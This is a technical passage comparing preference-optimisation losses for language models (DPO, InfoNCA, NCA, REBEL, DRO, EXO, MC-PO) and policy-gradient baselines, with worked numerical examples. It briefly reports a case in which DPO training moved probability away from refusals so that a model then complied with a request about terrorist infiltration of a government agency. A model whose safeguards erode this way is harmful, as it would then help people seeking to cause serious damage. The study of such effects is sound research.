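With two responses, the soft label of the better one is σ((r_w − r_l)/α). As α goes to zero this tends to 1, and the other label tends to 0. Only one term of the loss survives:

−log[exp(u_w) / (exp(u_w) + exp(u_l))] = −log σ(u_w − u_l)

This is the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues derive it without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, but they need a reward for every response instead.

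When the temperature α is above zero, the labels reflect the size of the score gap even with only two responses. For A and B at α = 1, the labels are 0.731 and 0.269, and the loss is lowest when u_A − u_B is exactly 1, the gap between their scores.

Chen and colleagues' default for UltraFeedback, an α of 0.01, is close to the DPO end of the range. In this dataset, GPT-4 rated four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from 0 to 10. At that α, a response rated half a point above another gets a soft label e⁵⁰ times as large. Unless ratings tie, the labels are effectively 1 for the best response and 0 for the other three, so the ratings only determine which response is best. InfoNCA still learns more from the dataset than DPO does from one pair per prompt, because it contrasts the best response with three others, but almost none of that gain comes from the size of the rating gaps. The largest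 α they tried was 3.33, at which a response rated one point higher gets a label only 1.35 times as large.

### NCA: which policy wrote this response?

NCA follows the original noise contrastive estimation and considers one response at a time. A coin toss decides whether the response comes from π_opt or π_ref. Given the response, the probability that it came from π_opt is

π_opt(y|x) / (π_opt(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)) = σ(r(x, y)/α − log Z(x))

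In the running example with α = 1, this is 72% for A and 11% for D. Z(x) no longer cancels, because there is no second response to compare with. Chen and colleagues therefore let the implicit reward u absorb the normaliser, defining the policy as π = π_ref × exp(u) with no division. The policy's version of the probability is then σ(u).

The loss has one term for responses from π_opt, which the classifier should recognise as such, and one for responses from π_ref. Importance sampling again replaces the missing samples from π_opt, and for K scored responses the NCA loss is

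−Σ [s_i log σ(u_i) + (1/K) log σ(−u_i)]

The first term raises the implicit reward of each response with a strength that depends on its soft label. The second lowers all of them with equal weight. The net push on u_i is

s_i σ(−u_i) − σ(u_i)/K

When every u_i is zero, this equals (s_i − 1/K)/2, half the InfoNCA push. The two losses therefore start training in the same direction, and their directions differ only once the implicit rewards have moved away from zero.

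Both losses need the rewards of the K responses and their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. The reference term matters because it is the known log-probability of the noise. When Chen and colleagues left it out and used β log π as the implicit reward, the KL divergence after training rose from 0.47 to 4.39 for InfoNCA and from 0.39 to 3.32 for NCA.

### Where each loss comes to rest

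Suppose training could set the implicit reward of each response freely. The InfoNCA pushes vanish when q_i = s_i for every response, which happens whenever

u_i = r_i/α + C

for any constant C. Only the differences between implicit rewards are fixed. For NCA, setting the push to zero gives σ(u_i)/σ(−u_i) = K s_i. The left-hand side equals exp(u_i), so

u_i = log(K s_i)

With α = 1 these values are the log-ratios of the optimal policy from the first section, from 0.946 for A to −2.054 for D. With α = 2 they become 0.599, 0.099, −0.401 and −0.901.

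The constant C makes no difference if responses A to D are the only possible ones, because their probabilities have to add up to one. A real prompt has far more possible responses than the dataset lists, so all the listed responses can lose probability to unlisted text. If they lose it in the same proportion, the InfoNCA loss stays the same, but the NCA loss would rise. The best response in a set always has a soft label of at least 1/K, so its resting point under NCA is never below zero. At that point, the response is at least as likely as it was under the reference policy.

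For preference pairs, NCA uses K = 2 and the limit of α at zero:

−log σ(u_w) − ½ log σ(−u_w) − ½ log σ(−u_l)

The implicit reward of the chosen response now has a finite optimum at log 2, as Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) also point out in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*. With β = 0.1, that makes the response 1,024 times as probable as under the reference policy. The rejected response's reward has no finite optimum, so the loss keeps pushing it down, with less and less force. In DPO, neither the two implicit rewards nor the margin between them has a finite optimum.

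### Why the chosen response can lose probability

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on this and describes it as DPO taking the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses to zero. The lost probability can go to bad responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case from Razin and colleagues in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from the refusals, and the model could then comply.

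The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards. If the rewards are 1 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.049. If they are −1 and −4, the loss is also 0.049, although the chosen response is now less likely than before training. The pairwise NCA loss is 1.386 before training, 1.033 in the first case and 1.479 in the second, so the second case has a higher loss than the untrained model.

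A loss that permits a fall does not by itself cause one, since DPO does push the chosen response up. The cause lies in the network, where changing the probability of one response changes others. After one small step of gradient descent on a single pair, the change in log π(y_w|x) is proportional to

|∇log π(y_w|x)|² − ∇log π(y_w|x) · ∇log π(y_l|x)

The first term is the squared length of the chosen response's gradient. The second, an inner product, measures how much raising one response's probability also raises the other's. When the two responses overlap strongly enough, pushing down the rejected one lowers the chosen one by more than its own push raises it. In the running example, with one adjustable score per response and equal probabilities, the expression is 1 and the chosen response's probability must rise. In a network, two answers with similar wording share most of the parameters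 that matter. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* attributes to several recent papers the finding that displacement is related to pairs with similar responses, which fits this explanation. Displacement can also occur with short responses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a result by Razin and colleagues in which DPO moves probability to undesirable single-token outputs.

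Pairs from other prompts can also interfere. In an experiment with 64 prompts, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one DPO step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of responses similar in meaning to it, and lowered the probability of the rejected one. When the update included many pairs, these side effects extended to the responses of other pairs, which the paper proposes as a possible cause of displacement. The literature review in *LeanPO* (2025), a paper on video models, adds two other explanations, limited model capacity and a poor starting point from earlier fine-tuning. These explanations are compatible, and researchers have not settled how much each contributes.

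NCA does not remove any of these causes. Its first step has the same direction as DPO's, so if that step lowers the chosen response's likelihood under DPO, it does so under NCA too. After that, the further this likelihood falls, the more strongly NCA pushes it back up. For example, with implicit rewards of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one, DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with the same strength, 0.047. NCA pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 0.597 and the rejected one down with a strength of only 0.009.

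Consistent with this account, Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of preferred responses falls during DPO training and rises during NCA training. When the training data are ratings instead of pairs, it falls under InfoNCA and rises under NCA. They suspect that this difference explains NCA's better results on mathematics, where the preferred response is often the correct solution.

Vu and colleagues trained CosyVoice, a speech model that produces sound as a sequence of tokens, with DPO and with NCA, using human recordings as chosen responses and the model's own output as rejected ones. At β = 0.1, the log-likelihood of the recordings fell by 0.348 per token under DPO and rose by 0.033 under NCA. None of the recordings tested became more likely under DPO, while 96% did under NCA. The NCA rise is small, but its resting point is also low, at a total gain of 6.93, or 0.035 per token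 for a sequence of 200 tokens.

A higher likelihood did not always mean better speech, however. When the chosen responses were human recordings, DPO raised the share of misrecognised words on one test set from 3.87% to 4.59%, while NCA lowered it to 3.76%. When Vu and colleagues took the chosen responses from a stronger speech model instead, DPO lowered the error rate to 3.27% and NCA only to 3.62%, even though the likelihood of the chosen responses again fell under DPO, by 0.318 per token. These are single results without a test of statistical significance, but they count against treating a falling likelihood as proof of damage. A model can lower the likelihood of the chosen responses without harm if it moves the probability to responses that are equally good or better.

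### What the theorems assume

Chen and colleagues prove that InfoNCA and NCA both reach π_opt, assuming unlimited data, a network that can represent any policy, and responses drawn from π_ref. In practice, the UltraFeedback responses came from various other language models, and the loss replaces Z(x) with an estimate from four responses. These departures from the assumptions affect the two methods very differently.

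InfoNCA's loss has the same best solution whichever model wrote the responses. Within any set of K responses, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by the same amounts as r/α. An implicit reward equal to r/α plus a constant for each prompt achieves this in every possible set at once. The estimate of Z(x) doesn't change this solution, because it affects only how much each set counts. In *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, Ma and Collins (2018) prove the corresponding result for the general technique, showing that the ranking version, from which InfoNCA derives, finds the correct distribution with any number of noise samples.

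For NCA the estimate of Z(x) matters. Suppose the dataset contains unlimited sets of K responses, all drawn independently from π_ref, with α = β = 1. A response such as A now appears in many sets, with a high soft label when its companions are poor and a lower one when they are good. NCA has to give it one implicit reward for all of them, the log of K times its average soft label. In the running example, this leads to the following policies:

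| Response | NCA, K = 2 | NCA, K = 4 | π_opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.383 | 0.505 | 0.644 |
| B | 0.298 | 0.293 | 0.237 |
| C | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.087 |
| D | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.032 |

NCA as implemented thus misses the optimal policy even with perfect data, and approaches it only as K grows. The learned policy stays closer to the reference policy than it should. Each response usually appears only once in a real dataset, but a network that generalises across similar prompts will average over different sets of accompanying responses in much the same way.

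Responses from other models cause a second error. If a prompt has only the responses A and B, NCA with α = 1 sets A at 0.380 and B at −0.620. If it has only C and D, NCA sets C at the same 0.380 and D at −0.620. C would then become more likely than under the reference policy, although the optimum makes it much less likely. This happens because NCA sets a response's absolute likelihood using its reward relative to the others in its set. Weak responses from another model therefore make mediocre ones too likely, and strong responses have the opposite effect. InfoNCA would set only the difference between C and D, and its value of 1 is correct.

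A scale β other than 1 adds a further difficulty. Ma and Collins show that the binary version of the technique, NCA's ancestor, is reliable only if the model's scores are normalised for every input. A language model meets this condition when β = 1, because the probabilities under π and π_ref both add up to one. Chen and colleagues' theorems also use β = 1, but their experiments use 0.01 or 0.1. In the running example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, NCA's resting point for A would require a probability of 1.66, which is impossible, so the policy ends up at a compromise. Longer responses have more room to gain probability, but not always enough. With Chen and colleagues' defaults for UltraFeedback, the resting point of the best of four responses is 2²⁰⁰ times its reference probability, but a 100-token response whose tokens each have a reference probability of 0.5 can become at most 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

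InfoNCA can still reach its optimum when β is not 1, but the temperature becomes α × β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, A gets a probability of 0.865, the same as with α = 0.5 and β = 1. The defaults of 0.01 for both give a temperature of 0.0001, at which the KL penalty has almost no influence on the optimum. Chen and colleagues train for only one pass over the data, and stopping this early presumably does more than the loss to keep the policy near the reference.

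Noise contrastive estimation also leaves open whether π_ref is a good choice of noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data, since a classifier learns little from an easy task. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) finds that the best noise still differs from the data, and that the best mixture is generally not equal parts data and noise. π_ref resembles π_opt only at high temperatures. At low temperatures, most responses from π_ref have negligible soft labels and provide little information about how the best responses differ from one another.

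Neither loss controls how responses outside the dataset share the remaining probability, and DPO's doesn't either. Given only A and B, with α = β = 1, NCA brings A to 0.366 and B to 0.134. If the remaining 0.5 of the probability all went to D, the average reward would be 0.37, below the reference policy's average of 0.5.

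## How else can reward values enter an offline loss?

InfoNCA cancels the normaliser Z(x) by comparing several responses to one prompt, and NCA lets the implicit reward absorb it. Several other losses start from the same formula:

r(x, y) = α log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α log Z(x)

They differ mainly in how they handle the last term. In most of them, the scale β of the implicit reward equals the temperature α, so u here denotes α log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

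### Matching the gap between two rewards

As in DPO, the difference between two responses to the same prompt does not contain Z(x). The gap in implicit rewards should then equal the gap in rewards, and a squared loss measures how far apart the two gaps are:

[(r₁ − r₂) − (u₁ − u₂)]²

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train a reward model on preference pairs, then use this loss to transfer its scores to the policy. The loss works on any two scored responses to the same prompt, without a label for which is better. Developers can compute all the scores once, before training the policy, and the reward model can be larger than the policy.

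DPO and this loss treat A and B in the running example differently. Suppose the data contain one label, A over B, and α = 1. The DPO push on the gap u_A − u_B is σ(−gap), which is always positive. The rewards of A and B differ by 1, so the regression push is 2(1 − gap).

| Gap u_A − u_B | Probability of A relative to B | DPO push | Regression push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.378 | 1 |
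| 1 | 2.72 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.047 | −4 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.00005 | −18 |

DPO keeps widening the gap, but more and more slowly. If the gap grows at a rate equal to the push, it takes 2.7 units of training time to reach 1, 22 units to reach 3 and about 22,000 to reach 10. Fisch and colleagues prove that when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own adjustable parameter, the gap at the DPO optimum is infinite for any β above zero. A larger β changes only how quickly training approaches this optimum.

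Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an earlier alternative to DPO, also produces a finite gap, by using the squared loss with the same target gap for every pair. It therefore needs only preference labels, but it treats a preference for A over B the same as a preference for A over D.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the regression loss leads to the optimal policy if the data cover every possible pair of responses. The reward can be any finite number and does not have to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real data cover very few pairs, so the loss, like DPO's, can miss errors in the probabilities of responses outside those pairs. The policy from the first section that gives D a probability of 0.528 has the right ratio of A to B, so its regression loss on that pair is zero.

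One remedy is to add a small multiple of KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the loss, which penalises the policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy would write. This divergence is 0.25 for the policy that favours D. A policy that assigns 0.366 to A, 0.134 to B and 0.25 each to C and D fits the same reward gap with a divergence of 0.06.

Fisch and colleagues derive this penalty from a pessimistic objective, under which the policy maximises its improvement over π_ref as measured by the least favourable of several reward models. According to their theorem, the solution is the optimal policy of one of these models, namely the one closest to π_ref. This holds if the set of models contains all weighted averages of its members, but not for every finite set. Suppose A and B are the only responses, one model scores A two points higher and the other scores B two points higher. Any move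 away from π_ref then lowers the expected reward under one of the two models, so the pessimistic policy stays at π_ref, which is optimal for neither.

### The same regression on fresh samples

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared loss for online training. In each round, the current policy π_t writes a response to every prompt, and a second response comes from either π_t or a stored dataset. A reward function scores both, and the policy then fits the reward gaps, with log-ratios relative to π_t instead of the original π_ref.

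If each regression is exact, a round multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr) and rescales, where η is one over the temperature. The changes accumulate because each round measures change from the previous round's model, not from the starting model. With η = 1, the probability of A in the running example is 0.644 after one round, 0.865 after two and 0.950 after three. REBEL therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds, or a KL penalty in the reward, to stay near the starting model.

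Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't require perfect regression. If the squared error is small on the responses in the training data, REBEL can perform nearly as well as any policy π′ that those data cover. The measure of coverage is the largest value of π′(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the source of the second response. In the running example, this value is 2.6 for π_opt when μ = π_ref. For long responses it can be enormous, which makes the guarantee weak.

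### Other ways to measure the mismatch

Squared error is only one way to compare the two gaps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe a family of losses that varies this choice. NVIDIA had used one member of the family to train its model Nemotron-4 340B. It turns both gaps into preference probabilities with σ and penalises the KL divergence between them. The push on the gap is then

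σ(η(r₁ − r₂)) − σ(u₁ − u₂)

For A and B with η = 1, this starts at 0.231 and reaches zero at a gap of 1, as it does with squared error. At a gap of 3 it is −0.222, compared with −4 for the squared loss, so a few pairs with extreme errors have less influence. Setting the target gap to infinity gives DPO.

With K scored responses, this version compares two softmax distributions, one from the rewards and one from the implicit rewards. It is the InfoNCA loss with η = 1/α, apart from a constant. The squared version for K responses subtracts the average of the other rewards from each reward, does the same to the implicit rewards, and compares the results. This amounts to applying the pairwise regression to all K(K−1)/2 pairs.

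Both versions also run on fresh samples. Sun and colleagues show that the squared version then has the same gradient as REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), so regression and policy gradients are separate techniques only when the data are stored. RLOO is a policy gradient method in which the baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. With two responses and an untrained policy, the gradient matches the one at the end of the ReMax section, where each response's reward is the other's baseline.

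### Learning the normaliser from single responses

All the losses so far need at least two responses per prompt. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down rates only one, so there is no second reward to subtract to cancel α log Z(x). One offline method, UNA, drops this term and fits the implicit reward to the raw score. In the running example with α = 1, this would require A to have a probability of 1.85, which is impossible.

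Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, keep the term and train a second network to predict it. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), minimises

½ [r(x, y) − V(x) − u(x, y)]²

over both the policy and the value function V. At the optimum V(x) equals α log Z(x), or 1.054 in the example, and the policy equals π_opt. Richemond and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if the stored data can contain every response that π_ref can write, and no others.

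The value of V affects the result here, even though V resembles the baseline of a policy gradient method. The proof that a baseline causes no bias requires responses from the current policy, and the stored responses come from another source. If they come from π_ref and V is fixed at 0, as it is in UNA, the policy with the lowest loss gives A a probability of 0.474 instead of 0.644, and D 0.074 instead of 0.032. Adding a constant to every reward would change this policy again. With samples from the current policy, V would not affect the average gradient, and DRO would become an ordinary policy gradient method with a KL penalty.

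The uniqueness proof also assumes many responses to each prompt, but DRO is meant for data with only one rated response per prompt. If every prompt has one response, setting V(x) equal to that response's reward brings the loss to zero while the policy stays at π_ref. In practice, the network for V can't memorise every reward, at least not immediately, so it has to predict from similar prompts. The policy learns the part of the reward that V doesn't predict, so DRO depends on V generalising well and not overfitting.

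### Choosing a reward whose normaliser is known

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* avoids learning Z(x) by transforming the reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the score of a response with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If scores are continuous, the quantiles of responses from π_ref are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or the reward model. The normaliser is the average of exp(quantile/α) over those responses, which is now a simple integral:

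Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/α) dq = α(exp(1/α) − 1)

At α = 1 this is 1.718 for every prompt. If we count half of each response's own probability as lying below it, the quantiles in the running example are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The average of their exponentials is 1.714, close to the continuous value. Because Z is known, the regression target for each response is its quantile minus α log Z, and training needs neither a second response nor a network for V.

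To estimate the quantile, developers need the scores of several reference responses to each prompt, and a small sample gives a rough estimate. For a response of median quality, the standard error is 0.25 with four reference scores and 0.05 with a hundred. This error is often less of a problem than the error in estimating Z(x) from raw rewards, where one rare response with a very high score can dominate the average. Developers can also use the same reference scores to estimate the quantile of a new response if a reward model is available to score it.

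A quantile preserves a response's rank but not how far its reward exceeds the others. If A's reward rose from 2 to 100, its quantile would still be 0.875. This protects training from a reward model with erratic extremes, but it also discards some of the information that developers keep explicit rewards to use.

### Standardising rewards within a group

Group-relative implicit fine-tuning (*GIFT*; Wang, 2025) removes Z(x) by standardising both the explicit and the implicit rewards. It samples a group of responses to each prompt from the current policy, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. It standardises the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) in the same way, and the loss is the average squared difference between the two sets of standardised values. Subtracting the mean cancels log Z(x), which is constant within the group, and dividing by the standard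 deviation cancels the temperature.

The rewards of A, B, C and D become 1.342, 0.447, −0.447 and −1.342. The log-ratios of the optimal policy become the same values at any temperature, since they are always r/α plus a constant. The loss is therefore zero both for the policy that gives A a probability of 0.644 and for the one that gives it 0.329. The ratio of the two standard deviations only shows which temperature the policy has reached, although Wang describes GIFT as using this ratio to determine the temperature for each prompt. The loss has the same minimum at every temperature, so the outcome depends on the path of training and on when it stops.

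Standardisation also causes a problem at the first step. The policy starts equal to π_ref, so all log-ratios are zero and so is their standard deviation. An implementation needs to avoid dividing by zero, for example by adding a small constant to the denominator.

The cancellation would work equally well on a stored group of scored responses, but Wang designed GIFT for fresh samples, and its gradient accounts for the policy's effect on which responses are sampled. The policy can therefore reduce the loss by no longer producing responses whose standardised reward and standardised log-ratio differ. If d is the first of these values minus the second, and s is the standard deviation of the log-ratios, the gradient gives each response a weight of 2d/s − d². When d = 3 and s = 1, the weight is −3, which is below the weight of 0 for a response whose values match. The update can thus lower the probability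 of a response because it scored much better than expected.

### Reversing the divergence

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, object to the direction in which DPO and InfoNCA measure the distance to the optimal policy. Their own method, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), takes K responses from the starting model, with a reward for each. As in InfoNCA, s is the softmax of the rewards divided by α, and q is the softmax of the implicit rewards. InfoNCA minimises KL(s ‖ q), which puts the target first and goes by the name of forward KL. EXO minimises the reverse KL:

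KL(q ‖ s) = Σ q_i log(q_i/s_i)

Sun and colleagues use the opposite convention and call the InfoNCA direction backward. The argument for the reverse direction is that maximising the standard objective J(π) is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π_opt), as the first section showed. Ji and colleagues prove that as K tends to infinity, the EXO gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of J(π), regardless of what the policy can represent. The InfoNCA gradient instead approaches the gradient of KL(π_opt ‖ π).

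In the running example, where the four responses are the only possible ones, the difference is visible from the first step. With α = β = 1, the pushes on the implicit rewards are as follows:

| Response | InfoNCA | EXO |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.394 | +0.375 |
| B | −0.013 | +0.125 |
| C | −0.163 | −0.125 |
| D | −0.218 | −0.375 |

The EXO column is identical to the average ReMax update. EXO and InfoNCA end at the same policy, but EXO raises B from the start, whereas InfoNCA first lowers B and corrects this later.

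Forward and reverse KL lead to different final policies only if the policy cannot represent π_opt. Suppose the optimal policy greets people with "Guten Tag" or "Good day", each half the time, and a restricted model has to choose the second word without seeing the first. Forward KL severely penalises the model for missing anything that π_opt writes, so the best policy gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, including "Guten day". Reverse KL penalises writing what π_opt would not write, so the best policy always uses the same correct greeting. Ji and colleagues call the first behaviour mean-seeking and the second mode-seeking, and argue that mode-seeking is better for a model that people will sample from.

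So the argument about the final policy does depend on limited capacity, as Ji and colleagues accept. They cite a proof from complexity theory that models which write one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the form π_ref × exp(r/α). The proof shows that hard cases exist, but not that the modest reweighting used in alignment is one of them. A large language model also sees the first word before it writes the second. The more general reason to care about the direction is that the two losses take different routes through training, and developers usually stop long before either loss reaches its minimum.

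EXO also has a version for preference pairs, which gives the chosen response a target probability of 1 − ε and the rejected one ε. With two responses, the only quantity to fit is the gap between their implicit rewards, so both directions of KL have the same minimum, at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 when ε = 0.1. The gap is finite because the labels are smoothed, and DPO with smoothed labels has its minimum at the same gap. This version therefore differs from ordinary DPO in both the direction of KL and the label smoothing, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of either.

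Reverse KL is also slow to correct large mistakes. If the gap is −5, so that the policy strongly favours the rejected response, the EXO push with ε = 0.1 is 0.048, while the DPO push with the same smoothing is 0.893. A policy gradient has the same weakness when the policy is confident in a wrong answer. Developers can compute the EXO loss on fresh samples without changing the best solution, but the proof that the loss follows J(π) requires responses from the starting model.

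### Treating rejected responses as samples for a normaliser

The last approach concerns a different normaliser. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, treat the chosen response y₀ as a sample from π_opt and fit a model p(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(u(x, y))/Z_p(x) to it by maximum likelihood. Here μ is a distribution that supplies candidate responses, and Z_p(x) belongs to the model in training, not to the reward. Estimating Z_p(x) from y₀ and M other candidates gives the loss

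−u₀ + log(exp(u₀) + exp(u₁) + … + exp(u_M))

With M = 1 this is the DPO loss. A rejected response therefore also serves as a sample for estimating a normaliser. The gradient of log Z_p(x) is the average of ∇u over responses from p, so the most useful samples are responses with high probability under p.

The resulting method, MC-PO, needs a dataset with one preferred response and several dispreferred candidates per prompt. At each step it draws the rejected response at random from the candidates, with probabilities proportional to exp(u). If A is the preferred response and the current implicit rewards of B, C and D are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.6, the method picks B about 2.5 times as often as D. A response like B is called a hard negative, because the policy does not yet separate it clearly from the preferred one. The online version, OnMC-PO, takes its candidates from the current policy, so it needs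 a scorer to identify the better ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated gradient of log Z_p(x) is unbiased if y₀ comes from p itself.

Explicit scores matter less in MC-PO than in any of the other methods. They can determine which response is preferred, but the policy's implicit reward selects the negative, and the loss does not depend on their size. The gap between A and B can still grow without limit, and MC-PO trains on that pair more often than on A and D, although B is nearly as good as A.

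Hard negatives may also aggravate likelihood displacement if they resemble the preferred response in wording. Fisch and colleagues show that, in a simple model that ignores word order, DPO moves the lost probability to text that repeats whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. MC-PO selects its negatives by implicit reward, which does not distinguish a candidate close in quality to the preferred response from one that merely shares most of its words.

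## How noisy is the training signal of each method?

ReMax estimates each update from a few randomly sampled responses, so two updates computed from the same policy can differ widely. Developers can reduce this sampling noise by generating more responses. DPO and NCA generate no responses during training, but they fit the policy to a limited number of labels or ratings, which contain mistakes and inconsistencies. Further training on the same data does not remove the resulting error. ReMax has this error too when its reward model was trained on such labels, and a baseline cannot correct it.

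### Gradient variance with two responses

Sampling noise is easiest to calculate for a policy with two possible responses. Suppose y₁ has reward r₁ and probability p, y₂ has the lower reward r₂ and probability 1 − p, and each response has one adjustable score. With a baseline b, the estimated gradient for the score of y₁ is

(r₁ − b)(1 − p) if the policy draws y₁, and −(r₂ − b)p if it draws y₂

The score of y₂ gets the opposite update. The average is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂), which doesn't contain b, as the unbiasedness proof requires. The two possible values differ by (1 − p)r₁ + p r₂ − b. A quantity that takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1 − p has a variance of p(1 − p) times their squared difference, so adding up both scores gives

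gradient variance = 2p(1 − p)[(1 − p)r₁ + p r₂ − b]²

The variance is zero if b = (1 − p)r₁ + p r₂. This optimal baseline weights each reward by the probability of the other response, because drawing the rarer response changes the scores more. The table applies the formula to two cases.

| Baseline | Value (rewards 10 and 8, p = 0.4) | Variance | Value (rewards 1 and 0, p = 0.9) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
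| None | 0 | 40.6 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Greedy response | 8 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.146 |
| Mean reward | 8.8 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.115 |
| Optimal | 9.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the first case, the average gradient has a squared length of 0.46. Averaging over a batch divides the variance by the number of samples, so reducing the variance to that same value takes 88 samples without a baseline and two with the greedy baseline.

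In the second case, the greedy baseline multiplies the variance by 81. The policy draws y₁ nine times in ten. Without a baseline, drawing y₁ produces an update of 0.1 and drawing y₂ produces none. With the greedy baseline, drawing y₁ produces no update and drawing y₂ produces one of 0.9. The average update is 0.09 either way, but the rare, large updates vary much more. The mean reward is almost as bad a baseline here as the greedy score. Li and colleagues trace this weakness of the mean reward to a 1991 result by Dayan.

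The variance can reach zero only because all gradients in this example lie along one line. In the running example with four equally likely responses, the variance is 0.81 when the baseline is the reward of the greedy response, B, and 0.625 when it is the mean reward, which is the best single baseline there. If the reward model's zero point moved so that the rewards were 102, 101, 100 and 99, the variance without a baseline would be about 7,576, but the other two variances would not change. Removing such an arbitrary offset is the largest and most reliable benefit of a baseline.

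For any number of responses, the baseline with the lowest variance is

b*(x) = average of |∇log π(y|x)|² r(x, y) / average of |∇log π(y|x)|²

The optimal baseline is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with longer gradients. Computing it takes much more computation than usual because it needs each response's gradient length separately, and training code normally adds the gradients together. The optimal token baseline, a method from 2026, extends the idea to individual tokens by using the squared gradient length accumulated up to each token. It approximates these lengths from the token probabilities, which the policy has already computed. If only the scores in the output layer are adjustable, the squared length for a sampled token a is 1 − 2π(a) + Σπ², where the sum runs over the vocabulary. When one token has probability 0.99, sampling it adds almost nothing to the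 total, while sampling an alternative with probability 0.01 adds nearly 2. Most of the noise therefore comes from the few points in a response where the policy was uncertain or sampled an unlikely token.

### When the greedy baseline helps

According to the variance formula, a baseline reduces the noise if it is closer to the optimal baseline than zero is. Suppose both rewards are positive. If p is below 1/2, the greedy response is y₂ and the baseline is r₂. The optimal baseline lies between r₂ and r₁, so r₂ is always closer to it than zero. If p is above 1/2, the baseline is r₁, and it helps only if r₁ < 2[(1 − p)r₁ + p r₂], or

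p < r₁ / (2(r₁ − r₂))

With rewards of 10 and 8, the right-hand side is 2.5, so the greedy baseline reduces noise at any p. The same is true whenever the worse response earns at least half the reward of the better one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1/2, and the baseline adds noise once the better response becomes the greedy one.

Proposition 3 in the main text of Li and colleagues' paper gives a different limit, 0.5 + 0.5 r₁/(r₁ − r₂). The paper's appendix derives 1/2 + r₂/(2(r₁ − r₂)), which equals the limit above, so the main text appears to have r₁ where it should have r₂. For positive rewards, the printed limit is never below 1, which would mean that the greedy baseline always reduces the variance. The paragraph after the proposition correctly states that it may not.

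Li and colleagues prove that variance falls only for the case of two responses. Their general bound on the variance does not show a reduction, because it uses the fact that the squared advantage is at most four times the largest squared reward. Without a baseline, the same argument gives a bound a quarter as large.

The two-response policy is also a poor model of long text in one respect. When it puts 90% of its probability on the correct answer, that answer has a very short gradient. A language model that solves a problem 90% of the time usually does so with many different solutions, each of them improbable, so the gradients of correct and incorrect responses may have similar lengths. In that case the noise is roughly proportional to the average squared advantage, which is

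Var(r) + (μ − b)²

where μ is the mean reward for the prompt. For a checker that gives 1 or 0 and a success rate of 90%, this is 0.9 without a baseline, 0.1 if the greedy answer is correct, and 0.09 with the mean reward. The greedy baseline now reduces the noise ninefold, whereas it increased it 81-fold in the two-response case. At a success rate of 50% it gives no improvement, since the result is 0.5 with a baseline of either 0 or 1. The mean reward would halve it.

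### Baselines from other samples

The other common way to avoid a value model is to estimate the mean reward from several sampled responses. In RLOO, this estimate is the average reward of the other K − 1 responses to the prompt. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that RLOO also averages the K gradient estimates, which reduces the noise further. ReMax generates two responses but computes a gradient only for the sampled one.

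Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response's own reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group happens to contain each of A, B, C and D once, the advantages are as follows:

| Response | Reward | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
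| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.342 |
| B | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.447 |
| C | 0 | 0.667 | −0.667 | −0.5 | −0.447 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.342 |

RLOO is unbiased because a response's baseline does not depend on that response. The group mean does depend on it, but this shrinks the average gradient without changing its direction, because the reward minus the group mean is always (K − 1)/K times the RLOO advantage (3/4 in the table). A higher learning rate makes up for the smaller gradient.

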